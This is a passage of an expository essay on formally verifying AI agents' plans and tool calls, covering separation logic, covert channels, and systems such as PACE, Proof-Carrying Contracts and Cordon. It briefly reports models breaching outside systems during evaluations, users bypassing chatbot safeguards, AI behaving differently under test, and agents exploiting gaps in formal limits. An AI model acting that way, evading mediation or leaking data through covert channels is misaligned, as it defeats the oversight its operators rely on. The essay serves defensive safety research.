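Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, starts with a short program that reverses a list by redirecting the pointers between its cells. If a second list shares any of those cells, the program damages it. A proof in ordinary logic therefore has to state that the lists don't overlap, and every further list adds more such statements. Reynolds builds this condition into a new connective, P ∗ Q, which means that the storage can be split into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other.

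The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when command C starts, C runs without a memory fault and Q is true if it finishes. The frame rule is:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

The frame rule requires that the program C assign no variable that the assertion R mentions. Jensen (2014), in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, explains the rule as saying that all data disjoint from a program's minimal footprint stay unmodified. O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, in *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*, call this style of proof local reasoning, because one proves something about a small part and extends the result to the whole.

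A plan verifier's frame assumption looks like the frame rule, but unlike the rule, it has to be taken on trust. The proof of the frame rule relies on Reynolds's definition of {P} C {Q}, under which a program faults if it touches storage it doesn't have, and any fault makes the statement false.

1. Suppose {P} C {Q} is true, and C starts with a piece of storage h₀ that satisfies P. Then C never touches an existing cell outside h₀, because that would be a fault.
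2. Add a separate piece of storage, h₁, that satisfies R. C behaves in h₀ as before and leaves h₁ unchanged.
3. R is therefore still true of h₁ when C finishes.

Under Reynolds's definition, a proof of {P} C {Q} also shows that P covers C's whole footprint, because the definition of the programming language determines what each command touches. Tool contracts have no comparable basis. If `delete` touches something that its contract omits, the call succeeds without a fault. A sandbox like the one Adam and colleagues propose comes closest to Reynolds's definition, since it turns some undeclared accesses into errors.

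The connective ∗ also handles cases where one file has two names. An older rule, the rule of constancy, uses an ordinary "and" (∧) where the frame rule uses ∗, and Reynolds notes that it fails in separation logic. Suppose a = `/drafts/plan.txt` and b = `/team/old/plan.txt` are the same file. With ∧, one can start from "a exists and b exists", delete a, and wrongly conclude that b still exists. With ∗, the starting formula is false, because one file can't lie in two parts that don't overlap, so the frame rule gives no conclusion about b. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) describe pointers as a particularly stubborn obstacle to modular proofs, because aliases (copies of the same address) are hard to track. A plan verifier that treats two different paths as two different files has the same flaw as the rule of constancy.

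### A derivation with one resource missing

Reynolds mentions that the same idea can describe how other kinds of resources are separated. Let Req(n) be the right to make n more requests this hour. One can split this right but not copy it, so Req(m + n) is equivalent to Req(m) ∗ Req(n).

Consider a shorter plan that deletes one draft, f, and mails a summary, t. Suppose the contract of `send` lists the request that it uses and the contract of `delete` doesn't. Here emp means that nothing is left:

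$$\{\mathrm{File}(f)\}\; \mathtt{delete}(f)\; \{\mathrm{emp}\}$$

$$\{\mathrm{Req}(1)\}\; \mathtt{send}(\mathrm{team}, t)\; \{\mathrm{Sent}(\mathrm{team})\}$$

The account has one request left. The derivation goes as follows.

1. The frame rule, with R = Req(1), extends the first contract to {File(f) ∗ Req(1)} `delete`(f) {Req(1)}.
2. The second contract starts from Req(1), which is what step 1 ends with.
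3. Joining the two gives {File(f) ∗ Req(1)} `delete`(f); `send`(team, t) {Sent(team)}.

Each step follows the rules, but the conclusion is false. The deletion uses the only request, and the service refuses the email. The correct contract for `delete` is:

$$\{\mathrm{File}(f) * \mathrm{Req}(1)\}\; \mathtt{delete}(f)\; \{\mathrm{emp}\}$$

With this contract, no requests remain for `send`, so the derivation stops at step 2 unless the plan starts with Req(2). The full drafts plan needs Req(26), so a verifier given the number of requests left on the account, 25, would reject the plan before the agent deleted anything. But a tool would have to report that number, which is reliable only if nobody else uses the account in the meantime.

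### Proofs that hold singly and fail together

In another invented example, a company runs 50 agents. Each has a proof that it sends at most 100 requests a minute to a database, and the database accepts 3,000 a minute from the whole company. If $r_i$ is the number of requests that agent i sends in a minute, the proofs together imply only:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50} r_i \;\le\; 50 \times 100 = 5{,}000$$

When all 50 agents are busy, the database refuses 2,000 of their 5,000 requests, yet all 50 theorems remain true. Separation logic shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Each proof starts from Req(100), an allowance of 100 requests. If the 50 starting conditions are joined with "and", a single allowance of 100 satisfies them all, because every agent may be counting on the same 100 requests. The separating conjunction ∗ instead requires a separate allowance for each agent, for a total of Req(5000),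 which the company doesn't have.

The company could instead limit each agent to 60 requests, since 50 × 60 = 3,000. This wastes capacity on quiet days, because if only ten agents have work, they can use only 600 of the 3,000. A central counter that hands out requests on demand wastes less, but every request has to go through it, and no agent's proof can show that the agent will get the requests it needs.

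The way the database counts requests also matters. An agent limited to 100 requests per clock minute may send 100 in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next. If the database counts requests over any 60-second period, even 30 agents with this limit can send it 6,000 in one such period.

Testing can easily miss the problem. Suppose each of the 50 agents is busy in half of all minutes, independently of the others, and sends 100 requests in each busy minute. Together they exceed the limit when more than 30 are busy at once. This happens in about 6% of minutes, so a five-minute test has roughly a 74% chance of finding nothing. If somebody schedules all 50 jobs for nine o'clock, the agents will exceed the limit every morning.

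### Confinement and complete mediation

Security researchers encountered undeclared resources long before AI agents, because a program can use them to leak data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns. The *confinement problem* is to stop the service from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Lampson points out that a leak, unlike a malfunction, generally leaves no evidence in the service's output.

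Some of Lampson's examples are ordinary, such as a service that saves the data to a file in its owner's directory. Others use things that people don't usually think of as storage. The service can encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can send one bit at a time by opening and closing a file while another program checks whether the file is in use. It can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which other programs can detect as a change in speed. Lampson calls this last method a *covert channel*, meaning a channel that nobody intended for information transfer.

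Preventing the confined program from calling any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson considers such total isolation impractical because programs depend on the operating system. He proposes that the customer decide in advance what the service may put into covert channels and that the operating system enforce this, for example by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. A customer who will accept some leakage can settle for a limit on its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the storage and billing channels adds little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

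Lampson's scheme also requires somebody to list every channel, and he doubts there is any rigorous way to do this for even a moderately complex system. The same doubt applies to listing the resources a plan uses.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it can't release them. The paper is better known for its design principles, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Moon and Varshney's premise about PocketFlow is a version of this principle for agents.

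Complete mediation would stop the agent from deleting a colleague's file with the administrator's password, because every use of the password would be checked. It helps less with resources that nobody treats as objects, such as Lampson's bill and processor load, which have no access check. Checking each access also doesn't limit the total number of accesses. Each of the 50 agents has permission to query the database, so all 5,000 requests pass unless the checker counts them.

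### A matrix for finding what was forgotten

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search for channels more systematic. It defines a shared resource as any object, or collection of objects, that more than one process may refer to or modify. The analyst draws a matrix with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation of the system. The analyst then reads the description of each operation and writes R in a cell if the operation refers to the attribute and M if it modifies it. For example, if the description of writing to a file contains the phrase "if the file is locked", the analyst writes R in the row for locks.

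Kemmerer used the table to look for leaks between processes, but it works just as well for finding what a set of contracts omits. The table for the drafts example might look like this, with some invented details about the server.

| Attribute | `list` | `read` | `delete` | `send` | In a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which files exist | R | R | R, M | | yes |
| A file's text | | R | M | | yes |
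| Lock on an open file | | R, M | R | | no |
| Synchronised copies | | | M | | no |
| Login credential | R | R | R | R | no |
| Request allowance | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | no |
| Storage space | | | M | R, M | no |
| The team's attention | | | | M | no |

Six of the eight rows appear in no contract. Storage space has an entry under `send` because the server keeps a copy of each sent email and does not send any more when the disk is full.

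The next step, the *transitive closure*, finds indirect dependence. When one operation refers to an attribute that a second operation modifies, the analyst copies the second operation's Rs into the first operation's column, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here `send` refers to the request allowance, which both `read` and `delete` modify, so its column gains Rs for the set of existing files, a file's text and the lock. The first R reflects the failure derived above, where whether the email goes out depends on how many old drafts there are. The lock also matters if the agent uses extra requests to retry a blocked deletion. The R for the text is a false alarm, because a request uses the same amount of the allowance whatever the file contains. The closure shows only where dependence is possible, so somebody has to examine each new entry.

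When an analyst adds a resource to the matrix because of one tool, they have to consider it for every other tool. An analyst who adds the request allowance because of `send` must then fill in the cell for `delete`, which was the line missing from the derivation. But the matrix can't supply a row for a resource that nobody has thought of. Kemmerer says that the method raises confidence but guarantees nothing. He also warns that a matrix built from an English description or a formal specification can't uncover every channel, and he recommends repeating the work on the code, which the people who run the agent don't have for most remote tools.

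His version also assumes that only one process runs at a time and that nothing interrupts an operation, which isn't true of 50 agents working in parallel. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, says the matrix works for channels that use stored values but not for those that use timing, although Kemmerer gives criteria for both.

Kemmerer measures how many bits per second a channel can carry, then decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. A team can treat the rows without a contract in the same way. The request allowance belongs in the contracts. Replacing the administrator's password with one that grants less access makes more sense than describing it better. The team may accept the minutes it takes to read an email.

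### How PACE states its premises

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the premises of their system, PACE, in unusual detail. PACE checks each tool call immediately before it runs. One check traces where the call's data came from and looks for a route from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. The other compares the call's declared effects with what the user's request authorises, including a budget.

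Li and colleagues claim that an irreversible or outward-reaching effect beyond the user's authority can occur only if PACE itself has altered the call in a way declared beforehand. This claim assumes that the system translates the user's request into permissions correctly, that the effect labels and the programs that validate arguments are right, and that mediation is complete. They add that counting how often the checks ran doesn't establish any of these assumptions. The program that builds the evidence and the verifier that checks it use the same labels, so both miss any effect the labels omit.

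PACE handles unknown resources more cautiously than the frame assumption does. If it can neither take a snapshot of a resource nor track its versions, it refuses the call. But it can't detect a hidden read inside a tool whose declared arguments are all valid. Li and colleagues list three other gaps: further external calls that a tool makes internally, text that the language model paraphrases, and changes that other software makes to a resource without going through PACE.

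Two calls that are each acceptable can cause a leak together. Suppose the verifier approves a call that reads a shared file and sends its contents over the network. The file is harmless at that point, but before the call runs, a second call writes a secret into it. The first call then sends the secret. PACE prevents this by giving the recorded state a version number, which every completed call advances, and cancelling any call approved under an old version. The tested prototype only checks versions within a single process. Agents on separate machines would need the full design, which also reserves the system for one call at a time.

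The version number helps only if every relevant change either goes through PACE or advances the number. Li and colleagues write that without this assumption, their result is "true of the store and false of the world". In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that were wrongly assumed to be isolated from outside systems. No formal proof was involved, but a proof that assumed the same isolation would not have covered what happened.

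Li and colleagues searched for successful attacks on 30 targets outside the user's authority. They succeeded on 21 against an undefended agent and on none against PACE (95% confidence interval 0% to 11.4%). The attacker had 50 attempts per target and used one language model. This is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, at least against that attacker, but it doesn't show how often the labels would be right for tools outside a benchmark.

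The tested configuration was also more permissive than the one with the full guarantee. It can allow a call that exceeds the budget if the call's effects are labeled as reversible, confined to the system and not lasting. In the drafts example, all 12 `read` calls could qualify, although together they use nearly half of the account's 25 requests.

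## From a compliant model to a safe outcome in the world

Even if a proof shows that no agent can exceed the budget, it covers only recorded spending, and the bank may charge more. Similarly, a proof can show that every recorded deletion obeys the deletion rule, but not that nobody loses work, which is what people care about.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew this distinction in 1997, in their work on software requirements. A *requirement* is a statement about the world that people want to be true, such as "no colleague loses work". A *specification* is a condition that engineers can build a machine to meet, such as "the agent deletes only files that the server lists as the user's". Getting from one to the other takes a set K of facts about the world:

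$$\text{specification},\; K \;\vdash\; \text{requirement}$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the requirement follows from the specification and K together. In the drafts example, K would have to include the facts that the server lists the right owners and that no colleague depends on a file that belongs to the user. The verifier proves only that the plan meets the specification, so the evidence for K has to come from somewhere else.

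### The world-safety theorem

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work through this argument for AI agents. In their system, the agent submits a proof before each tool call instead of committing to a plan. The proof must show that the call will keep the policy true, whatever the tool returns and whatever the agent can't see. It must also show that the tool's model covers the call. Otherwise a call that the model excludes would pass vacuously, much like the document agent with its empty list of tool calls. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Although the agent proves one call at a time, the step from the model to the world is the same as for a plan.

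The earlier argument about the synchronised laptop used a projection, which gives each world exactly one state. Ciliberto and colleagues use a looser relation, ρ(w, s), which means that state s is a valid description of world w. For example, a record of "at most €1,060 spent" is valid whether the real figure is €1,020 or €1,060.

Four conditions connect a compliant state to a safe world:

- *Coverage*: the model of a tool admits every state that a real call can reach, including the states along the way and any changes that other people make during the call.
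- *Fidelity*: if the state describes the world when a call begins, it goes on describing it throughout the call.
- *Adequacy*: every world that a compliant state describes is safe.
- *Isolation*: the agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock accepts, and can't influence a call once it is running.

If φ is the policy and a call can lead from the pair (w, s) to the pair (w′, s′), fidelity and adequacy are:

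$$\rho(w,s) \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(w',s') \qquad\qquad \rho(w,s) \wedge \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

The theorem also requires a sound proof checker, an Airlock that runs as designed, and a proof that the Airlock's own actions comply with the policy. Under all these conditions, a call-by-call proof shows that the world stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does.

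1. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that obeys the policy and describes the world.
2. Suppose that both are true when a call begins. The checker has accepted a proof that every state the model admits obeys the policy. By coverage, the real call reaches only such states, so the policy holds throughout the call.
3. By fidelity, the state also describes the world throughout the call.
4. By adequacy, the world is therefore safe during the call. When the call ends, the state still obeys the policy and describes the world, so the argument works again for the next one.

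Between calls, the Airlock acts by itself, for instance to close the contract at its deadline, and the same reasoning covers those actions.

Isolation, which requires complete mediation, extends the theorem to hostile agents. It means that coverage and fidelity don't have to allow for anything the agent might do on the side while a tool is running, so engineers can study each tool with no agent present and reuse the result for every agent. But isolation doesn't restrain anybody else, such as a colleague or a payment provider. Designers can also easily overlook that if the language model runs on an outside company's servers, the text of every draft that `read` returns goes to that company. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this discloses information even when the Airlock checks every tool call.

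### What a machine can check

Each premise of the theorem has a part that a program can check and a part that people have to accept on other evidence.

| Premise | A machine can check | People must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | the same proof, using a second, independent checker | that the logic and the checkers are right |
| The Airlock's own actions | a proof, before the contract starts, that they keep to the policy | that the model of those actions is right |
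| The Airlock runs as designed | which version of the software is running | that the hardware and the operating system do their part |
| Coverage | a proof about a tool whose code is available | that remote services behave as described |
| Fidelity | a proof that the tool records a payment before requesting it | that the provider charges no more than it agreed to |
| Adequacy | a proof that ρ and the policy imply Safe | that Safe expresses what they want |
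| Isolation | the settings of the sandbox | that the agent has no unknown way out |

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording, for each premise, the proof of it, who has promised to keep it true, what reduces the risk that it fails, or who has accepted that risk. A promise gives the parties somebody to hold responsible, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true. The researchers have formalised the theory in Lean, but they leave open whether agents can find the required proofs in time and what resources that would take.

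### A €2,000 budget

In their running example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family and may spend at most €2,000, including fees. Let a be the amount that the booking service really charges and b the amount on record. The record is a valid description if a ≤ b, the policy requires b ≤ 2,000, and the world is safe if a ≤ 2,000. Adequacy is then simple arithmetic:

$$a \le b \le 2{,}000$$

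Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent records €1,900 of bookings and the service adds a 6% fee that the record omits. The policy still holds because 1,900 is less than 2,000. But the service charges 1,900 × 1.06 = €2,014, so a is greater than b. Fidelity has failed, and the family is €14 over budget despite a valid proof.

The repair is to record the maximum charge before requesting the payment. For each payment j, let $r_j$ be the amount the Airlock sets aside, $u_j$ the spending limit it sends to the provider, and $a_j$ the final charge. Then:

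$$\sum_j a_j \;\le\; \sum_j u_j \;\le\; \sum_j r_j \;\le\; 2{,}000$$

Each inequality depends on something different. The provider has to keep each charge within its limit. The payment tool has to set the money aside first, and nobody else may use the account's credentials. The agent has to prove the last inequality before each call.

If the fee is at most 6%, a €1,900 booking requires setting aside €2,014. The agent can't prove that this is within the budget, so the Airlock refuses the call. The highest price the Airlock can accept is €1,886.79. The money has to be set aside before the call is sent because the provider may charge the card before its confirmation arrives, and the theorem covers every moment in between. The entry also has to stay on record if the request times out, because the provider may have received it anyway.

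This can leave part of the family's budget unused. If the fee turns out to be 2%, the €1,886.79 booking costs €1,924.53, which leaves €75.47. And if the provider breaks its promise and charges 8%, careful recording won't keep the booking within budget.

Whether the original €14 overspend is a failure of fidelity depends on what the record means. If the parties define b as the sum of the quoted prices, then €1,900 is accurate and fidelity holds, but adequacy fails because a limit on quoted prices doesn't imply a limit on charges. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar point about hotel bookings. "The hotel confirmed the room on Monday" stays true if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, but "the room is booked" does not. Giving a record a narrower meaning makes fidelity easier to achieve but adequacy harder. In the drafts example, "the user owned this file at ten o'clock" is safer to record than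 "the user owns this file", but it gives less reason to think that deleting the file at eleven is harmless.

The earlier faults in the drafts example also fit this scheme. If the record is supposed to contain every message that leaves the system, a `send` that secretly reports its recipients is a failure of fidelity. The synchronised laptop is a failure of adequacy, because the state describes the server correctly but the colleague still loses her files.

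### The only copy of a colleague's work

Adequacy can fail even when the agent causes no hidden effects. Suppose a colleague wrote a chapter directly into one of the user's 12 old drafts and kept no other copy. The file belongs to the user and is in `/drafts`. The agent reads it, deletes it, and mentions it in the summary. The contracts declare all of these effects, the policy permits them, the record is correct, and nobody synchronises the folder, but the colleague has still lost her chapter.

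The vocabulary can express the deletion but not the fact that made it harmful. If Safe means "no colleague loses work", then a compliant state describes this world even though it isn't safe. If Safe means "the agent deletes only the user's files", a machine can prove adequacy, but the colleague still loses her chapter. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore separate the proof of adequacy from the question of whether Safe is the right condition. In one of their examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates and destinations match. They suggest having a language model search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but are useless, and show them to the parties before they sign. This might have helped here if the search had produced a case with a jointly written draft.

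A rule could use the record of editors mentioned earlier to protect the chapter, but it would also protect every draft in which a colleague corrected a typo.

It may be easier to change the world than the model. Suppose the server keeps deleted files for 30 days. Ciliberto and colleagues call a property that a service keeps true a *domain invariant*. If K(w) is the invariant, and p(w) again the state that describes w, adequacy needs only:

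$$K(w) \wedge \varphi(p(w)) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

Here Safe has to mean "colleagues can recover their work for 30 days". That is less than the colleague would like, since she has to notice the loss within that time. But it covers the chapter and any other file whose importance nobody foresaw, and it doesn't require a list of who needs what. Somebody still has to make sure the server keeps the files and the agent has no tool for emptying the bin.

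### Judgements about content

Other harms depend on what a text says. If one of the old drafts is a letter about somebody's pay, no simple formula can settle whether the summary's wording is harmful. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an *expert*, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel example, hotels need a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the expert gives the hotel a 5. If the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded 5, so it can't keep asking until it gets a better answer.

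The formal guarantee then covers the expert's verdict but not the quality of the hotel. Fidelity requires only that the record match the expert's answer. Adequacy concerns whether a hotel rated 7 is actually good, and a hotel could word its description to win a high rating. In the drafts example, if an expert checked for confidential content, any leak it missed would go out in an email with a valid proof.

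A policy can also harm people who have no say in it. The colleague didn't write the deletion rule, and the user who approved it may not know that she uses the folder. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others, and that an enforceable contract could make collusion or threats more credible. Their system does not decide which agreements to allow.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

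Some harms come from a combination of steps that would each be acceptable alone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads log files, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the engineers on duty. Each step is normal for the job, but the logs contain a secret access key, and information derived from it ends up in the message.

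Cordon treats the task as one *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all get cancelled. File changes happen in a separate copy of the workspace, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each step used. At the end it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. In the access-key example, the recorded path runs from the logs through the summary to the message, so Cordon can block the message even if it no longer contains the key word for word.

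Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An agent without safeguards caused the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defences prevented it in 14 cases, missed it in 26, and detected it too late in five. Cordon prevented it in all 45. However, the team wrote the workflows, and the rules Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation, as with Soteria's 100% conformance. On samples of two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it.

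Chen and colleagues criticize safeguards that check each call separately. A plan verifier checks the whole sequence, so it could enforce a rule such as "nothing derived from the logs goes into a message". But it doesn't have the contents of the logs before execution, so it would have to forbid every such message, including the harmless ones, unless someone specified in advance which logs contain secrets.

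One of the five kinds of risk is mass deletion. In the example, a clean-up command stays inside the allowed workspace, but Cordon cancels it because the number of deleted files exceeds a threshold. This rule wouldn't help the colleague with the lost chapter. A threshold of ten would stop the drafts agent from doing its job, but a threshold of 20 would let all 12 deletions through. The harm comes from deleting one particular file, which a count can't distinguish from the others. Cordon could still help by delaying the deletions until somebody has looked at the list, if they recognise the chapter. It can't take back an email it has released, and it doesn't cover side effects it can't observe.

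### Whether a single check can be enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of protection, however good, can certify an agent's safety, because the information needed to judge safety arrives in stages. In their example, a care worker sends a robot to check on the residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot moves, a check of its plan can establish that it may enter those rooms and won't disturb anybody's rest period. Only information about the current situation can show that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and only monitoring during the trip can detect that a resident has just stepped into the corridor.

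They propose a layer for each stage, where what one layer guarantees is what the next one assumes. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities that the three layers keep their guarantees, then:

$$\Pr(\text{all three hold}) \;\ge\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

The chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. If three layers each hold with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability. But Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate these probabilities for language-model agents from theory. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly, and the probabilities need new estimates whenever the language model changes.

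The point about timing is right and applies to plan verifiers. A proof completed at 10:00 can't take account of a colleague who starts editing a draft at 10:05. The stronger claim, that safety needs at least three layers, is partly a matter of definition, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that performs all three checks at the right times as three layers in one component. The third stage is also more distinct in the robot example than it would be for an agent that handles files and email. For the drafts agent, looking up a file's owner just before deleting it belongs to the second stage, and it is less clear what would be left for the third.

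More layers also don't help when none of them has the relevant information. Every layer's guarantee could hold while the agent deletes the colleague's chapter, because the deletion matches the user's request, runs on a working server, and finishes without errors.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A larger dispute centres on whether people can supply the missing premises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification), and a verifier that connects the two. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Under the paper's definition, the world model should include all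 potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests support a conclusion about real use only if real use resembles the tests, which is doubtful for a system that could recognise a test and behave differently, or one powerful enough to create situations nobody has seen before. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers' models of rivers were imperfect, but they were good enough when combined with a safety margin. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a perfect model of the world either. They grade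 world models by level, and they allow for uncertainty by using several models or a probability distribution over models.

Critics, including Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay, doubt that anybody can build an adequate world model for the harms that matter most. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has long treated modelling the environment as one of the main challenges for verified AI. Both sides therefore agree that the problem is hard, but they disagree about whether it is manageable.

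The critics' case is strongest as a dilemma. A narrow model will omit something relevant, which the verifier can't detect, while a model broad enough to be safe will admit so many bad outcomes that no useful action passes. In the drafts example, a colleague loses files if the model lacks the Replicate effect, but if the model includes Replicate without information about devices, the agent can't clear a single folder. A rule such as "never harm a human" would require a model of human bodies, institutions and reactions to the AI system itself. The comparison with bridges also has a limit, because a river's force isn't directed at a bridge's weakest part. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent pursuing a goal within formal limits tends to end up where those limits don't provide the intended protection.

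Stating the guarantee as a probability doesn't avoid the problem. Let G mean that the model includes everything relevant. Then:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{harm} \mid G) + \Pr(\text{not } G)$$

Suppose a verifier proves that, if the model is adequate, the chance of harm is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something relevant, the bound on the overall chance of harm is just over 1%, about 10,000 times higher. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference to the overall bound. Using many models instead of one helps only if at least some of them include the missing factor.

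Proponents can reply that the same inequality applies to testing, where G would mean that real use resembles the tests. A world model at least has its assumptions written down, so other people can challenge them one at a time. This is a good reason to build explicit models, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining probability is small.

A better reply is to shrink the part of the world that the model has to describe. The design of Proof-Carrying Contracts shows how this could work for Ciliberto and colleagues' payments and bookings. Isolation limits what the agent can affect. For anything still outside anyone's control, the model needs only a bound or a list of outcomes. For example, a metered service can charge no more than a certain amount per hour, and a hotel holds a reservation until a stated time. An airline may cancel a flight, so the contract must leave the agent a permitted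 way to continue or stop if that happens. Engineers can verify a payment module once and reuse it in many contracts, as long as its conditions still hold and the other modules don't interfere with it.

This answers the critics where the harm has a clear boundary, such as money leaving an account whose provider enforces limits. It doesn't answer them for an agent whose job is to persuade people, do research or write software for others to run, because the important effects happen after the output has left any system anyone could isolate. Dalrymple and colleagues intend their approach for AI in general, including systems more intelligent than humans, and for those systems the critics have the better argument so far.

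## Where formally verified software has failed

Plan verifiers are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on how often a proof's premises fail comes from ordinary software. Teams have proved compilers, distributed systems and cryptographic libraries correct, and other people have then spent months looking for bugs in them. The failures they found have four kinds of cause:

- *Unmodelled behaviour*: the model has no term for what went wrong, as with the copies on the colleague's laptop.
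- *False assumption*: the guarantee relies on something outside the proof, such as a network or an unproved piece of code, that behaves differently from what people assumed. A `delete` that also removes comments is an example.
- *Wrong specification*: the condition in the proof differs from what people wanted.
- *Faulty tool*: the verifier, or a program around it, accepts something it should reject or never checks it.

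### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep several servers in agreement. Each has a machine-checked proof about its server code. The researchers read the code and documentation and tested the assumptions they thought might be wrong. They also ran the servers while duplicating and reordering network packets, cutting disk writes short and producing spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

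They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | the specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | the build program reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | a line break inside a client's request makes the server run a second command |
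| Shim layer, disk | 3 | the server discards its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | the server crashes when another server falls too far behind |

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions. For example, Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

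One of the resource bugs was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover stack memory, just as the contract of `delete` did not cover the request allowance.

To demonstrate the first specification bug, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug because, in their view, the property they had set out to prove doesn't require handling each request exactly once. The other specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar client that repeated the condition of the branch it was in, so it was always true, like the document agent's rule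 about an empty list of tool calls.

The most alarming bugs were in IronFleet's tools. Its build program ran the verifier on each file and read the report. If the prover crashed, the report still began with a line that listed no errors, and the build program stopped reading there. After a crash, it would therefore accept any program, even one that asserted "false". IronFleet also came with mismatched libraries that made the prover crash.

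In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, the difficult rules for keeping servers in agreement. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. A proved component can fail only if its code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

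But those 12 bugs were only about 2% of the 555 in the sample, and another 390 were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly didn't have. Proving the protocol correct removes a hard kind of bug, but it wouldn't have prevented most of the bugs users reported. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and asks which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, which can't be determined from the study.

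### CompCert and other compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

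"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

The proof didn't cover CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the source code, and six bugs there caused CompCert to mistranslate programs. In one case, it produced the wrong result for a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1. Two further bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. These did no harm because the next program in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed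 it would. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

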